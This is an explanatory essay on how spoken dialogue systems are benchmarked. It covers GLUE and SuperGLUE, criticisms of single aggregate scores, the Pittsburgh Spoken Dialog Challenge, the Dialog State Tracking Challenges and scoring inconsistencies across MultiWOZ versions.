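# Common benchmarks for spoken dialogue systems: what a GLUE for dialogue would have to measure

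## Spoken dialogue systems, GLUE and the case for a common test

A spoken dialogue system is a computer system that talks with a person by voice. Examples include telephone timetable lines, the assistants in phones and smart speakers, and the talking robots that some laboratories hope to place in hospitals and shopping malls. Many of the conversations are task-oriented, meaning the person wants to get something done, such as booking a table, while others are open-ended chat.

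Researchers have been building spoken dialogue systems for decades, and for most of that time they have struggled to tell which of two systems is better. One group counts successful hotel bookings, while another tests on bus enquiries and asks callers how satisfied they were, and the two results can't be compared. Researchers working on written language had a similar problem, and from 2018 many of them adopted a common test, the General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE). Dialogue researchers were asking for common measures before GLUE existed and still are, so they can learn from how GLUE worked, how quickly it stopped being useful and what its critics object to.

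### One request, two architectures

A cascade is a dialogue system built as a chain of separate parts, starting with a speech recogniser that turns sound into text. Suppose a caller says "a cheap hotel for Friday" and the recogniser returns "a sheep hotel for Friday". One of the five words is wrong, so the word error rate (wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken) is 20 per cent.

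The text then goes to a language model, which has to identify the intent and the slots. The intent is what the user wants done, here finding a hotel. The slots are the details the system needs to do it, here the price range "cheap" and the day "Friday". The system records these in the dialogue state, which holds everything the user has asked for so far. People spread their requests over several turns, so the system has to update the state as they talk. If the caller goes on with "make that Saturday, and it's for two", the system must replace the day, add the number of guests and keep the price range. It then searches a hotel database and composes a reply, which a speech synthesiser reads out.

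An error in one part of a spoken dialogue system affects the parts that follow. If the speech recognizer hears "cheap hotel" as "sheep hotel", the price slot stays empty and the system offers the caller an expensive hotel. A score taken at the end of the conversation can reveal the failure but not which part caused it. Scoring each part separately locates the fault, but parts that work well individually may still produce a bad conversation.

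An end-to-end speech model does the same job as a single model, taking in audio directly and answering in text or audio. It can pick up paralinguistic information, meaning what a voice conveys beyond the words. A caller who says "Friday?" with a rising tone is probably unsure of the date, and a plain transcript may lose that hint. Bram Willemsen, a doctoral student at KTH in Stockholm, wrote in *YRRSDS 2023* (2023), the proceedings of a yearly roundtable for young researchers in the field, that a system that passes only a transcript to its language model misses prosodic cues that may be vital to the meaning. According to the organisers' notes from the same meeting, participants saw end-to-end designs becoming the standard but found them hard to interpret.

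Both designs now usually contain a large pretrained language model, called the backbone, which makes them hard to compare. If an end-to-end model with a strong backbone beats a cascade with a weak one, we learn little about the two architectures. A fair comparison needs a baseline, a reference system used to measure what a new method adds. Ideally, the baseline has the same backbone and training data as the new system and differs from it in only one respect.

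### GLUE as the template

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled nine tasks in written English for *GLUE*. They made none of the datasets from scratch, choosing ones the field already considered interesting and hard. Each item is a single sentence or a pair of sentences, and the system answers with a label or, in one task, a number.

| Task | What the system decides | Training examples | Metric |
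|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical English | 8,500 | Matthews correlation |
| SST-2 | whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 67,000 | accuracy |
| MRPC | whether two sentences from the news mean the same | 3,700 | accuracy and F1 |
| STS-B | how similar two sentences are, from 1 to 5 | 7,000 | two correlation coefficients |
| QQP | whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | 364,000 | accuracy and F1 |
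| MNLI | whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or neither | 393,000 | accuracy, on familiar and on new genres |
| QNLI | whether a Wikipedia sentence contains the answer to a question | 105,000 | accuracy |
| RTE | whether one sentence implies another | 2,500 | accuracy |
| WNLI | whether a sentence still follows when a noun replaces its pronoun | 634 | accuracy |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Matthews correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for uninformed guessing, so a system gains nothing on CoLA by always giving the more common answer.

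All entrants use the same training and test data. They run their systems on the test items and upload the answers to the GLUE website, which scores them. The GLUE team obtained unpublished test labels for CoLA, QQP, MNLI and WNLI, so entrants could not train on the answers. Entrants could still learn something about the hidden labels from repeated submissions, so the site accepts only two a day from each user.

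Where a task has two metrics, the site averages them into one task score *s*. The overall score is the plain mean of the nine:

S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₉) / 9

This number determines a system's rank on a public leaderboard, which also shows the task scores. Because the tasks are weighted equally, an item in a small test set affects S much more than an item in a large one. WNLI has 146 test items and QQP has 391,000, so one WNLI item changes S roughly 2,700 times as much as one QQP item.

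A dialogue suite might want to copy two other parts of GLUE. The first is a diagnostic set of 1,100 examples, which the team wrote by hand and tagged with the phenomenon each one tests, such as double negation or knowledge of the world. It does not count towards S and is meant to show what kind of mistake a system makes. The second is a set of baselines with public code. Wang and colleagues trained their own models under identical settings, without tuning them for each task, so that they could fairly compare training on all tasks jointly with training on each one separately. The best jointly trained model scored 70.0, the highest of all the baselines, and the best separately trained model scored 66.5. A model that only averages word vectors scored 58.9.

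The rules put no limit on architecture. Any program that can produce answers for the nine tasks may enter.

### How long the headroom lasted

In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) estimated how well people do on GLUE. They hired crowd workers, gave them short instructions and 20 practice examples per task, and collected five answers to each of up to 500 test items per task. The majority vote scored 87.1. The best system scored 83.9 on 24 May 2019. By early July the best score was 88.4, according to *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019). Models therefore passed the human score within those six weeks, about fifteen months after GLUE appeared.

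The human score was a low bar, and Nangia and Bowman presented it as a conservative estimate. On QQP, their workers had seen 20 examples and the models 364,000, and the models scored more than 12 F1 points higher. Nangia and Bowman also found it hard to write instructions that matched the dataset's labels. On CoLA, an earlier group of annotators with training in linguistics had scored 71.3, compared with 66.4 for the crowdworkers. When Nangia and Bowman kept only the items on which all five workers agreed, the human score rose to 93.7. BERT, a 2018 pretrained language model that most of the leading entries built on, scored 83.5 on the same items. When BERT was limited to 500 training examples per task, its score on the full test fell from 80.5 to 68.5.

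By then most of the GLUE team had a successor ready, SuperGLUE, which keeps the leaderboard, the hidden labels and the single average but has eight harder tasks. Some involve answering questions about a whole passage, and others involve identifying the likelier cause of an event, the sense of an ambiguous word or the person a pronoun refers to. Wang and colleagues chose them from about 30 proposals after an open call. Bowman and Dahl, in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021), recalled that the organisers had to drop the large majority of the submissions because BERT already did as well on them as a majority vote of crowd workers. On the eight chosen tasks, the best baseline scored 71.5, compared with 89.8 for people.

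The new gap lasted nineteen months. Pengcheng He and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *DeBERTa* (2020) that a single model with 1.5 billion parameters had reached 89.9 by 29 December 2020. A combination of several such models stood at 90.3 on 6 January 2021. This pace matters to anyone planning a suite for dialogue, because two carefully designed benchmarks, the second made expressly to be harder, were each useful for comparing models with people for less than two years.

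### What critics hold against such suites

A model can pass the human average on SuperGLUE without beating people on every task, as the AI Index (2021), a yearly statistical report on the field, warned. The DeBERTa model that passed that average with a score of 89.9 beat the human figure on three of the eight tasks and lost on five. Its largest lead, about 9 points, was on MultiRC, a test of reading across several sentences. Without that task, people would have stayed ahead by about 1.2 points. The human figure for MultiRC came from the dataset's makers, who had measured it on only part of the test set that SuperGLUE uses. Other human figures are also based on little data. According to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), some come from the majority vote of five crowd workers on 100 random test items.

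Wang and colleagues, of the GLUE team, said they weighted the SuperGLUE tasks equally because it was the simplest rule and they lacked a fair criterion for choosing other weights. In *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, Shavrina and Malykh (2021) proposed using the geometric mean, the n-th root of the product of n scores. One bad result lowers a geometric mean more than an arithmetic one. Under this rule, humans rose from sixteenth place to first on the GLUE leaderboard of May 2021, and from third to first on SuperGLUE.

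This finding is weaker than it looks, because the choice of tasks did more to change the order than the kind of mean. On SuperGLUE, Shavrina and Malykh averaged ten scores, including two diagnostic sets that the official score leaves out. People also lead DeBERTa on a plain sum of those ten, by 894.4 to 882.55. On the eight official tasks alone, the scores they print give DeBERTa a geometric mean of about 89.9 and people about 89.1. The GLUE reshuffle seems to have a similar cause. The human figure fits the ten published human results, but the models' figures fit only if an eleventh, much lower score is included.

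In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) tested directly how the choice of tasks affects a benchmark's rankings. They took the SuperGLUE scores of some 55 models and ranked the models again for each of the 70 ways to choose four tasks out of eight. Six different models came first across those selections, and almost 60 of the 70 top-three rankings disagreed with one another. Many of the models were variants of a single architecture, so small gaps between neighbours may account for some of the changes in rank. Even so, the choice of tasks strongly affects which model wins. Dehghani and colleagues also object that averaging heavily penalises a model that fails on one task, even if a user needs only the task at which it excels. They still consider benchmarks indispensable, and their remedies include clearer guidelines, significance tests and benchmarks that change over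 time.

Ranking gets harder still when each task has several metrics, as it would in a dialogue suite that records correctness, delay and length of reply. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond Arrow*, using HELM, an evaluation framework that stores several metrics for each model, and an exam covering 57 subjects. They counted each metric as one vote on which of two models was better. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. Each model lost to one of the others by two votes to one, so no ranking can match all three results. They found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. Averaging the ranks avoids cycles, but in 44 subjects, adding another model could reverse the order of two models already on the list.

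Economists know this problem from Arrow's theorem of 1950, which proves that no voting rule for three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions for every possible pattern of votes. Gordienko and colleagues argue that real metrics do not produce every possible pattern. Majority voting among metrics gives a consistent ranking if the models can be arranged on a line so that each metric ranks them lower the further they are from a single point, which may differ between metrics. They checked 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, and in 1,426 of them, about 41 per cent, this condition held in all 57 subjects. Two other conditions can also make the ranking consistent. A designer can therefore test whether a single ranking makes sense before publishing one, and should expect that it often will not.

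In *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (2020), Ethayarajh and Jurafsky accept that leaderboards have produced more accurate models, but argue that fairness, efficiency and robustness have suffered as a result. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers gives developers no reason to prefer a model that runs on a phone over one that needs a rack of processors. Because users want different things, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky ask leaderboards to require figures on practical concerns, from which each user can compute a personal ranking, rather than adopt a single better formula for everyone. This seems the right remedy for spoken dialogue, because callers notice a two-second pause that a score for correct answers doesn't measure.

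Entrants may also learn the test rather than the skill. WNLI gives some reason to suspect this. At GLUE's launch, no baseline beat always giving the more common answer, which scores 65.1, and many entrants submitted that answer. By mid-2019, a trick for generating extra training data had raised the best score to 90.4. The gain may reflect a better grasp of pronouns or only skill at one format. Bowman and Dahl note that nobody has a general way to prove that a benchmark measures the ability it stands for, and that experts easily find faults in models with very high scores. GLUE's diagnostic set supports their point. In 2019, when the main score was already above the human figure, the best diagnostic result was 0.42, compared with 0.80 for people.

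Benchmarks usually protect their test sets by limiting submissions. SuperGLUE allows two a day and six a month, and forbids entrants to use the unlabelled test items in development. Bowman and Dahl caution critics that test sets built from current models' failures may only push developers to move the errors elsewhere.

People can also read too much into the result. Raji and colleagues observed in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) that GLUE had become a marker of progress for the whole field, although it consists of particular tasks in one language. A "GLUE for dialogue" would encourage the same reading, and people would soon take a good score on hotel bookings as evidence of skill in conversation.

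### Four obstacles to comparing dialogue systems

None of these objections justifies the status quo. Without a common suite, the choice of tasks still decides which system does best, and each research group makes that choice for itself. Four obstacles prevent researchers from comparing results across spoken dialogue systems.

GLUE's tasks share a simple format, with a sentence or two as input and a label as output. Dialogue datasets differ in their domains, their lists of intents and slots, and how they record what the user wants. A system that sorts banking questions into 77 intents and another that sorts requests to a home assistant into 64 both report an accuracy, but the two figures aren't comparable. Even on one dataset, researchers may divide the data differently, with or without a separate portion for tuning. *DialoGLUE* (Mehri, Eric and Hakkani-Tur, 2020) calls the lack of standardisation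 in datasets and evaluation one of the "core roadblocks" to more general conversational systems, and introduces a suite modelled on GLUE to address this. The suite tests understanding of written text, not speech.

Shared baselines are rare. Koji Inoue of Kyoto University explained why in *Challenges and Approaches in Designing Social SDS in the LLM Era* (2023), a short position paper for the 2023 roundtable. Robotics has a common software framework, the Robot Operating System, while groups working on spoken dialogue often have to build everything themselves. A new system then differs from its rivals in recogniser, backbone, synthesiser and training data all at once, so researchers cannot show which difference produced the gain. Inoue asked for standard datasets and standard experimental systems, and hoped for a common system that would include both. The paper is concerned with conversations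 among several people, for which data are scarce, and it does not propose a GLUE-style suite. In the same volume, Qian (2023) listed standardised frameworks and common ways to do ablation studies among topics for discussion, but did not argue for them. An ablation study removes one part of a system to see what the part contributed, so a common method would be directly relevant to the lack of shared baselines.

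Metrics differ as well, which is the oldest of the four complaints. In *Towards Standardized Metrics and Tools for Spoken and Multimodal Dialog System Evaluation*, Möller, Engelbrecht and colleagues (2012) wrote that evaluations were still "individual undertakings in most areas". Published standards already existed. The International Telecommunication Union had published a set of interaction measures for spoken systems in 2005, including error rates and durations, and another for systems that combine speech with other channels in 2011. There was also a questionnaire for callers, though its first version had no scale for the quality of the system's voice.

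Möller and colleagues wanted common metrics, models that predict user satisfaction from those metrics, and programs that simulate users. The prediction models had been disappointing. The best known, PARADISE (1997), estimates user satisfaction as a weighted sum of measurements from the conversation, but its weights do not carry over well from one system to another. One likely reason is that a weighted sum cannot represent measurements that are best at a middle value, such as the length of a booking call, which can be too long or too short. More flexible statistical methods had not done markedly better. A common test therefore needs both shared metrics and evidence that those metrics track what callers care about. Eleven years later, Inoue found that research on conversational robots was still relying on subjective ratings that other laboratories struggle to reproduce.

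Even with common data and metrics, finding out which of several designs is better takes enough compute to train and run all of them under matched conditions. Mehri and colleagues compared four versions of BERT under four training procedures on seven datasets, which makes 112 results, each from its own training run. In their experiments with small amounts of data, they repeated each run five times with different random seeds to average out random variation. BERT handles only text and was small even then. A matched comparison of a cascade with an end-to-end speech model needs audio throughout and much larger backbones, and few university groups can pay for that. A shared suite helps if someone runs the baselines once and publishes the scores, since later groups then need to train only their own system. It does not help a group that is studying architecture and finds no published model that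 differs from its own only in architecture.

The people who would use such a suite also have doubts about it. The organisers' notes in *YRRSDS 2024* (2024), from the following year's roundtable in Kyoto, record a worry that models become over-specialised and start "gaming" the tests, doing well on particular benchmarks without improving in general. Participants also complained about BLEU, which counts the word sequences a reply shares with a reference answer. A good reply in open-ended chat may share almost none. They asked for real-world tests and for evaluation based on what users need, with less weight on how human a system seems.

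GLUE could keep its answers secret because each item had only one answer. A call about a cheap hotel can succeed in many ways, so a test that scores whole conversations needs another method to stop entrants from preparing for it.

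## The Spoken Dialog Challenge and the Dialog State Tracking Challenge

In 1995 Morena Danieli and Elisabetta Gerbino compared two spoken systems that gave Italian train times. One asked callers to confirm details with a yes or no. The other repeated the details in its next question and left callers to object if any were wrong. The system that asked for confirmation completed more enquiries, but its conversations were about twice as long, and Danieli and Gerbino had no way of telling whether completion or length mattered more.

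Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE* (1997), proposed to settle such questions by asking callers how satisfied they were. Their formula combines task success and the costs of a conversation into one score:

performance = α·N(κ) − Σ wᵢ·N(cᵢ)

The term κ (kappa) measures task success. The evaluators give each caller a scenario, such as finding an evening train from Torino to Milano, and write down the values that caller and system ought to exchange: two cities, a part of the day and a departure time. Afterwards they compare these with the values actually exchanged. If P(A) is the share that match and P(E) is the share that would match by chance, then

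κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

A system that gets 79.5 per cent of the values right, where chance would give 7.9 per cent, has a κ of 0.777. Walker and colleagues argued that this correction for chance lets researchers compare systems that do different tasks.

Each cᵢ is a cost, a measure that a good system keeps low, such as the number of utterances or the number used to repair a misunderstanding. N converts each measurement to a Z-score by subtracting the mean over all the conversations and dividing by the standard deviation, which puts κ, seconds and utterances on one scale. The weights α and wᵢ set how much each term counts.

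The evaluators ask callers to rate their conversations and use multiple linear regression to find the weights that best predict the ratings from κ and the costs. They can then estimate satisfaction from these measurements without further surveys.

Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data for 16 callers, eight for each of two systems modelled on Danieli and Gerbino's. Longer conversations tended to have more repairs (the correlation was 0.91), so the number of utterances added nothing significant and they dropped it. The regression gave a weight of 0.40 to κ and 0.78 to repair utterances.

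| | System A, asks for confirmation | System B, does not |
|---|---|---|
| Mean κ | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| N(κ) | +0.24 | −0.24 |
| Mean repair utterances | 27.0 | 10.1 |
| N(repairs) | +0.69 | −0.69 |
| Performance | 0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69 = −0.44 | +0.44 |

System B ranks higher even though it gets fewer details right, because these imaginary callers disliked repairs more than they valued accuracy. With so few callers, the difference falls just short of statistical significance.

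The example also shows why the weights may not suit another system. Repairs and call length rose together, so the weight on repairs partly reflects call length. On a telephone line where long calls contain few repairs, the same weight would give wrong predictions. Möller and colleagues named this interdependence of the measurements as one reason such models generalise poorly. The Z-scores also depend on which conversations are in the pool, so adding a third system to the comparison changes the scores of the first two. Walker and colleagues urged caution about applying a fitted formula to other systems or tasks, and wanted researchers to repeat the fitting on many of them to learn which factors generalise.

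### Real callers in Pittsburgh

A more direct way to compare systems is to have them answer the same telephone line. Carnegie Mellon University ran such a line, Let's Go, which gave bus times in Pittsburgh. From March 2005 it answered the evening calls of the Port Authority, the local transit agency, and it had handled more than 130,000 calls by the time of the challenge. The university released the Let's Go software and years of recorded dialogues so that other groups could build systems for the same job. *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010* (Black, Burger and colleagues, 2011) reported the results of a competition between four systems, including the one already in service.

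To protect the service for Pittsburgh's passengers, the organisers began with a control test. The callers were mostly dialogue researchers from around the world, and few of them knew Pittsburgh. A web page showed them eight scenarios, mainly in pictures to avoid influencing their wording, and each caller spoke to each system twice. One system, which a graduate student had built alone as a class project, had connection problems and succeeded on only about 38 per cent of its calls. The organisers left it out of the live test.

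The other three took turns on the real line in two-day blocks during July and August 2010, with 14 days each and the same mix of weekdays and weekends. They received 1,871 calls, and the caller spoke in 1,733 of them. Black and colleagues judged success by hand, counting a call as successful if the system gave the right schedule or correctly said that no bus was available. They accepted a stop within 15 minutes' walk and a time within an hour of the one requested.

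| System | Control calls | Live calls with speech | Success, control | Success, live | Word error rate, control | Word error rate, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYS1 | 91 | 633 | 64.9% | 60.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| SYS3 | 75 | 430 | 89.4% | 64.6% | 27.9% | 42.5% |
| SYS4 | 83 | 670 | 74.6% | 71.9% | 27.5% | 35.7% |

SYS3 was the best system by a wide margin when researchers called, but SYS4 was the best when passengers did. This reversal is unlikely to be due to chance, because the gap between the two systems was about two and a half times its standard error in both tests. Testing only in the laboratory would have led to choosing the wrong system for Pittsburgh's passengers.

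Black and colleagues traced much of the reversal to speech recognition. Success fell similarly in all three systems as the word error rate rose, and SYS3's error rate rose most between the control test and the live line. They suspect that dialogue design was partly responsible. SYS4 asked for one piece of information at a time, and its live callers used an average of 1.63 words per turn, compared with 2.22 for SYS3. The researchers in the control test may have spoken much the same way whatever the prompt. If so, the word error rate depends on how a system asks its questions as well as how good its recogniser is.

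Ranking the systems by success alone also ignores SYS3's speed. Its live calls averaged 80 seconds, against 126 for SYS4. Danieli and Gerbino had met the same trade-off fifteen years earlier. Even success proved hard to define. If a passenger asks for a bus to the airport and none leaves from that stop, "no" is a correct answer. It is more useful to add that the 28X leaves from two blocks away, but a yes-or-no measure of success treats both answers alike. Black and colleagues asked whether success should be a number instead, but could not say how to calculate it. PARADISE has a similar gap, since κ is no higher when a system suggests an express train instead of a slow one.

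The live test also took a lot of work. The Port Authority changed its schedules about every three months, often with only a few days' notice, and each team had to update its system. Calls had to reach computers in the teams' own laboratories, one of them in Europe, where the connection was less reliable. The results also didn't show which part of SYS4 accounted for its success, because the systems differed in their recognisers, prompts and methods for deciding what the caller wanted.

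### Comparing trackers on recorded calls

The Pittsburgh challenge also produced a large collection of recorded calls. Jason Williams, a Microsoft researcher who had taken part in it, complained that work on belief tracking was split among teams, techniques and domains, with no careful comparison of methods. In *A belief tracking challenge task for spoken dialog systems* (2012), he proposed using the calls to compare systems on a single component, the belief tracker.

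A belief tracker tracks the dialogue state while allowing for the possibility that the system misheard. It assigns probabilities to several possible values for each slot instead of recording only one. In an example from the challenge's organisers, the system asks which part of town the caller wants and the caller says "the north uh area". The language-understanding component gives a score of 0.2 to North African food and 0.1 to the north of the city. If the caller then asks for a cheap place in the north, a tracker that kept both possibilities can discard North African food.

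Williams wanted the organisers to release labelled dialogues and scoring code, and to hold back a test set. The Pittsburgh calls came from passengers with real needs, and the live challenge had by then run twice, with three systems in each round and 500 to 1,500 recorded dialogues per system. Williams also listed decisions the scorers would have to make in advance. For example, a tracker's accuracy depends on whether they count every turn, only the turns after a caller first mentions a slot, or only the turns that mention it.

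The Dialog State Tracking Challenge (DSTC) began the following year. *The Dialog State Tracking Challenge Series* (Williams, Henderson and colleagues, 2014) describes how a round works. The organisers release labelled dialogues, a baseline tracker and the scoring scripts. Several months later they release test dialogues without labels, and the teams have a week to return their trackers' output. The organisers then score it and publish the results and the labels.

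| Round | Dialogues | Callers | What the round tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSTC1 (2013) | 15,000 | Pittsburgh bus passengers | tracking a goal that almost never changed |
| DSTC2 (2014) | 3,235 | paid crowd workers looking for restaurants | goals that changed in about 40 per cent of dialogues |
| DSTC3 (2014) | 2,275 for testing, with DSTC2 data for training | paid crowd workers looking for restaurants, pubs and coffee shops | slots and values absent from the training data |

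GLUE reduces each system to one number. Because the field had no agreed metric, the DSTC organisers instead computed about ten metrics for different parts of the dialogue state and different choices of turns, producing more than 1,000 figures per entry. After the first round, they checked which metrics were correlated and picked three that were mostly independent.

The best known of the three measures is accuracy. When applied to the user's whole goal, it is called joint goal accuracy, the share of turns at which every slot in the tracked state is correct. Another, called L2, is the squared distance between the tracker's probability distribution and the right answer. A tracker that gives 0.7 to the right value and 0.3 to a wrong one scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, and zero is perfect. The last measures how well a tracker's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. It is the share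 of right answers that the system would accept with its confidence threshold set to give a false-acceptance rate of 5 per cent. Because this share is calculated only over right answers, even an inaccurate tracker can score well, so the figure is only comparable between trackers of similar accuracy.

With common data and scoring, the teams could see which methods worked. In DSTC2, the best trackers reached about 78 per cent accuracy, compared with 72 for the baseline. Using the language-understanding output they were given, they could have reached at most 85 per cent, because speech recognition errors had removed the right value in the remaining cases. The best trackers therefore closed a little under half of the gap between the baseline and that limit. Before the series, most researchers had used generative models, which describe how a user's goal produces the noisy words the system receives.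 The most successful entries were discriminative models, which learn to predict the goal directly from the evidence, and these became the dominant approach.

The results of the third round were less flattering. *The Third Dialog State Tracking Challenge* (Henderson, Thomson and Williams, 2014) reports on 28 trackers from seven teams, only about half of which beat the best baseline on joint goal accuracy. That baseline was a set of hand-written rules that did not depend on the domain. The test dialogues included slots that were absent from the training data, such as whether a pub had a television or a coffee shop had internet access. At least three teams did worse, relative to the baseline, on the familiar slots than on the new ones. Henderson and colleagues suggest that these teams had tuned their trackers too closely to the training data and used more general methods for the new slots. A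 research group that published results only on its own data, without a strong baseline, could easily have missed this problem.

### What recorded calls leave out

Every tracker in a DSTC round receives the same words from the same callers, so differences in score come from the trackers. But the recordings contain only the callers' replies to the original system. Suppose that system was unsure about "the north uh area" and asked for the part of town again. A system with a better tracker might have recommended a restaurant in the north straight away. The recording has no reply to that recommendation, so the organisers can only score the tracker on the caller's answer to the repeated question.

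This matters more if a system's behaviour strongly affects what callers say, and results from the challenges suggest that it does. In the DSTC3 training data, users changed their minds about at least one slot in 41.1 per cent of dialogues, compared with 16.5 per cent in the test data. They did so most often after the system told them it couldn't meet their request. The Pittsburgh results also support this, if SYS4's narrow questions did make its callers easier to understand.

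The organisers knew about this problem and accepted it mainly for practical reasons. Williams wrote in the 2012 proposal that many research teams could not build a complete dialogue system without specific funding, whereas a test on recorded dialogues had "a much lower barrier to entry". The turnout supports this, since about nine teams entered each round of DSTC, while the live challenge of 2010 tested four systems. Williams also argued that belief tracking was worth studying by itself because improving it was already known to improve whole conversations.

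That second argument is weaker because it relied on laboratory studies and one deployment with real callers. Williams acknowledged that belief tracking had sometimes made performance worse in that deployment, because the callers and conditions didn't match the model's assumptions. To guard against this, the DSTC organisers took their test dialogues from a system whose dialogue manager, the part that decides what to say next, did not appear in the training data. This penalises a tracker that is fitted too closely to one system's behaviour, but it doesn't show how callers would respond to a system that used the new tracker.

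The later rounds used paid crowd workers instead of bus passengers, which took them further from real use. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2019) cites experiments in which a large enough group of crowd workers gave evaluations about as good as those from a laboratory. This is limited reassurance after the Pittsburgh results, because SYS3 had looked best in the laboratory.

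Researchers have since tried using simulated users, which can respond to whatever a system says, to get live interaction without the expense of real callers. The 2010 challenge had already invited groups to submit simulated users. After three rounds of the tracking challenge, Henderson and colleagues wrote that researchers still needed to verify that higher tracker scores on recorded dialogues led to better complete systems.

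## MultiWOZ: one dataset, scores that could not be compared

The organisers of the tracking challenges scored every entry themselves, with the same scripts. Many researchers then moved to MultiWOZ, a larger dataset of written conversations released in 2018. Anyone could download the dialogues, the test answers and some scoring code, and each research group scored its own system. Readers compared the groups' results because they used the same few metrics and the same 1,000 test dialogues, but many of those comparisons were unsound.

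### Typed conversations with a human "wizard"

Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues (2018) collected the dialogues for *MultiWOZ* with the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a person plays the part of the machine. One crowd worker played a tourist in Cambridge and received a task, such as finding a four-star hotel in the centre with free wifi and booking it for three people. Another played a clerk, who entered the tourist's requests into a web form to search a database. The form also recorded the dialogue state, so nobody had to label it separately. Several workers could contribute to one dialogue, each reading the earlier turns before writing the next. Some tasks began with a request that nothing in the database satisfied, so the tourist had to change it.

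A total of 1,249 workers produced 10,438 dialogues with 115,434 turns. The dialogues cover restaurants, hotels, attractions, trains, taxis, hospitals and the police, and about two thirds involve more than one of these domains. The training set has more than five times as many dialogues as DSTC2's. Because the workers typed everything, a system tested on MultiWOZ doesn't have to handle speech recognition errors, though other researchers later made spoken versions.

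### Joint goal accuracy and the changing labels

Under joint goal accuracy, a tracker gets no credit for a turn if any slot is wrong. A tracker that fills five slots, getting each right 95 per cent of the time with independent errors, would have a joint goal accuracy of 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent.

MultiWOZ trackers usually follow about 30 slots. On version 2.1 of the dataset, a 2019 tracker called TRADE got 96.6 per cent of slots right, but its joint goal accuracy, the share of turns with every slot right, was only 45.6 per cent. Slot accuracy overstates a tracker's performance because most slots are empty at any given turn and leaving them empty counts as correct. Joint goal accuracy is harsh, partly because errors persist. If the tracker misses the price range in the second turn, every later turn also counts as wrong until it recovers.

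Such a strict metric is also sensitive to labeling mistakes, since one wrong label can make a correct tracker fail the whole turn. *MultiWOZ 2.1* (2019) reported substantial noise in the original MultiWOZ labels and corrected them, and Zang, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) found further errors for *MultiWOZ 2.2*. In *MultiWOZ 2.3*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2020) focused on dialogue acts, the labels for what an utterance does, such as requesting or informing. Ye, Manotumruksa and Yilmaz (2021) then spent a month correcting the test and validation labels by hand for *MultiWOZ 2.4*. They also compared the scores of two trackers, SUMBT and TRADE, across all the versions.

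| Version | Main change | SUMBT, joint goal accuracy | TRADE, joint goal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | original labels | 48.8% | 48.6% |
| 2.1 | corrections to 32% of state labels | 49.0% | 45.6% |
| 2.2 | corrections in 17.3% of utterances, new slot definitions | 49.7% | 46.6% |
| 2.3 | corrected dialogue acts, labels for words that refer back | 52.9% | 49.2% |
| 2.4 | corrections in 41% of test and validation turns | 61.9% | 55.1% |

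Ye and colleagues changed the labels of about 40 per cent of turns in the test set alone. A tracker that reproduced their labels perfectly would therefore have scored only about 60 per cent on version 2.1, roughly the same as the best trackers at the time. Some of those trackers may have learned the earlier annotators' habits, such as sometimes labelling a tourist's request for a train after 10:00 as 10:15.

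The corrections also changed the ranking. Of eight trackers that Ye and colleagues tested, SOM-DST rose from fifth on version 2.1 to second on version 2.4, while SimpleTOD fell from fourth to seventh. To deal with the noise, SimpleTOD's developers had already cleaned part of the test labels, and TripPy's had built a table of acceptable variants. Ye and colleagues considered the resulting comparisons unfair. The labels in version 2.4 still involve judgement, because a tourist who says the hotel "does not need to have internet" may want a hotel without it or may not care.

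### How the replies are scored

Researchers use three other metrics for the replies themselves. BLEU, which came from machine translation, measures how closely the system's wording matches the clerk's:

BLEU = 100 × min(1, e^(1 − r/c)) × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of the system's n-word sequences that also occur in the clerk's replies, c is the length of the system's text and r is the length of the clerk's. The exponential term penalises a system for being too brief.

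The Inform rate is the share of dialogues in which the system offers something that fits the user's goal in every domain. The Success rate is the share in which it also gives all the details the user wanted, such as a phone number. Many papers add the three figures together:

Combined score = BLEU + 0.5 × (Inform + Success)

The UBAR system, for example, had reported scores of 17.0 for BLEU, 95.7 for Inform and 81.8 for Success, which give a combined score of 105.75 out of a possible 200. A point of BLEU counts twice as much as a point of Success.

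Before computing any of these metrics, researchers delexicalise the replies, replacing names, addresses and numbers with placeholders. The reply "HOTEL-NAME is in the north, and its number is PHONE" does not show which hotel the system is offering, so the scoring code has to find it by searching the database with the dialogue state.

### Thirteen systems under one scorer

Nekvinda and Dušek (2021) examined how research groups carried out these steps for 13 systems in *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*. Seven were end-to-end, which for written dialogue means the system tracks the state itself and writes the reply. The other six were policy-optimisation systems, which receive the correct state and only have to decide what to say.

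They found five styles of delexicalisation. In a sentence about a gallery with a "free entrance fee", one group's code replaced "free" with a price placeholder and another's left it unchanged. Among replies with a placeholder in at least one style, only 17.5 per cent were identical in all five. Each group applied its own style to the clerk's replies too, so their BLEU scores measured similarity to different texts. Groups also differed in how they split text into words.

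Database searches differed as well. Some treated "4pm" and "16:00" as different times, which hurts end-to-end systems most because other systems receive times in a standard form. The database also doesn't show whether a booking is possible, since the original clerks were sometimes instructed to refuse one. Some groups took this information from the test labels, while others let their systems behave randomly.

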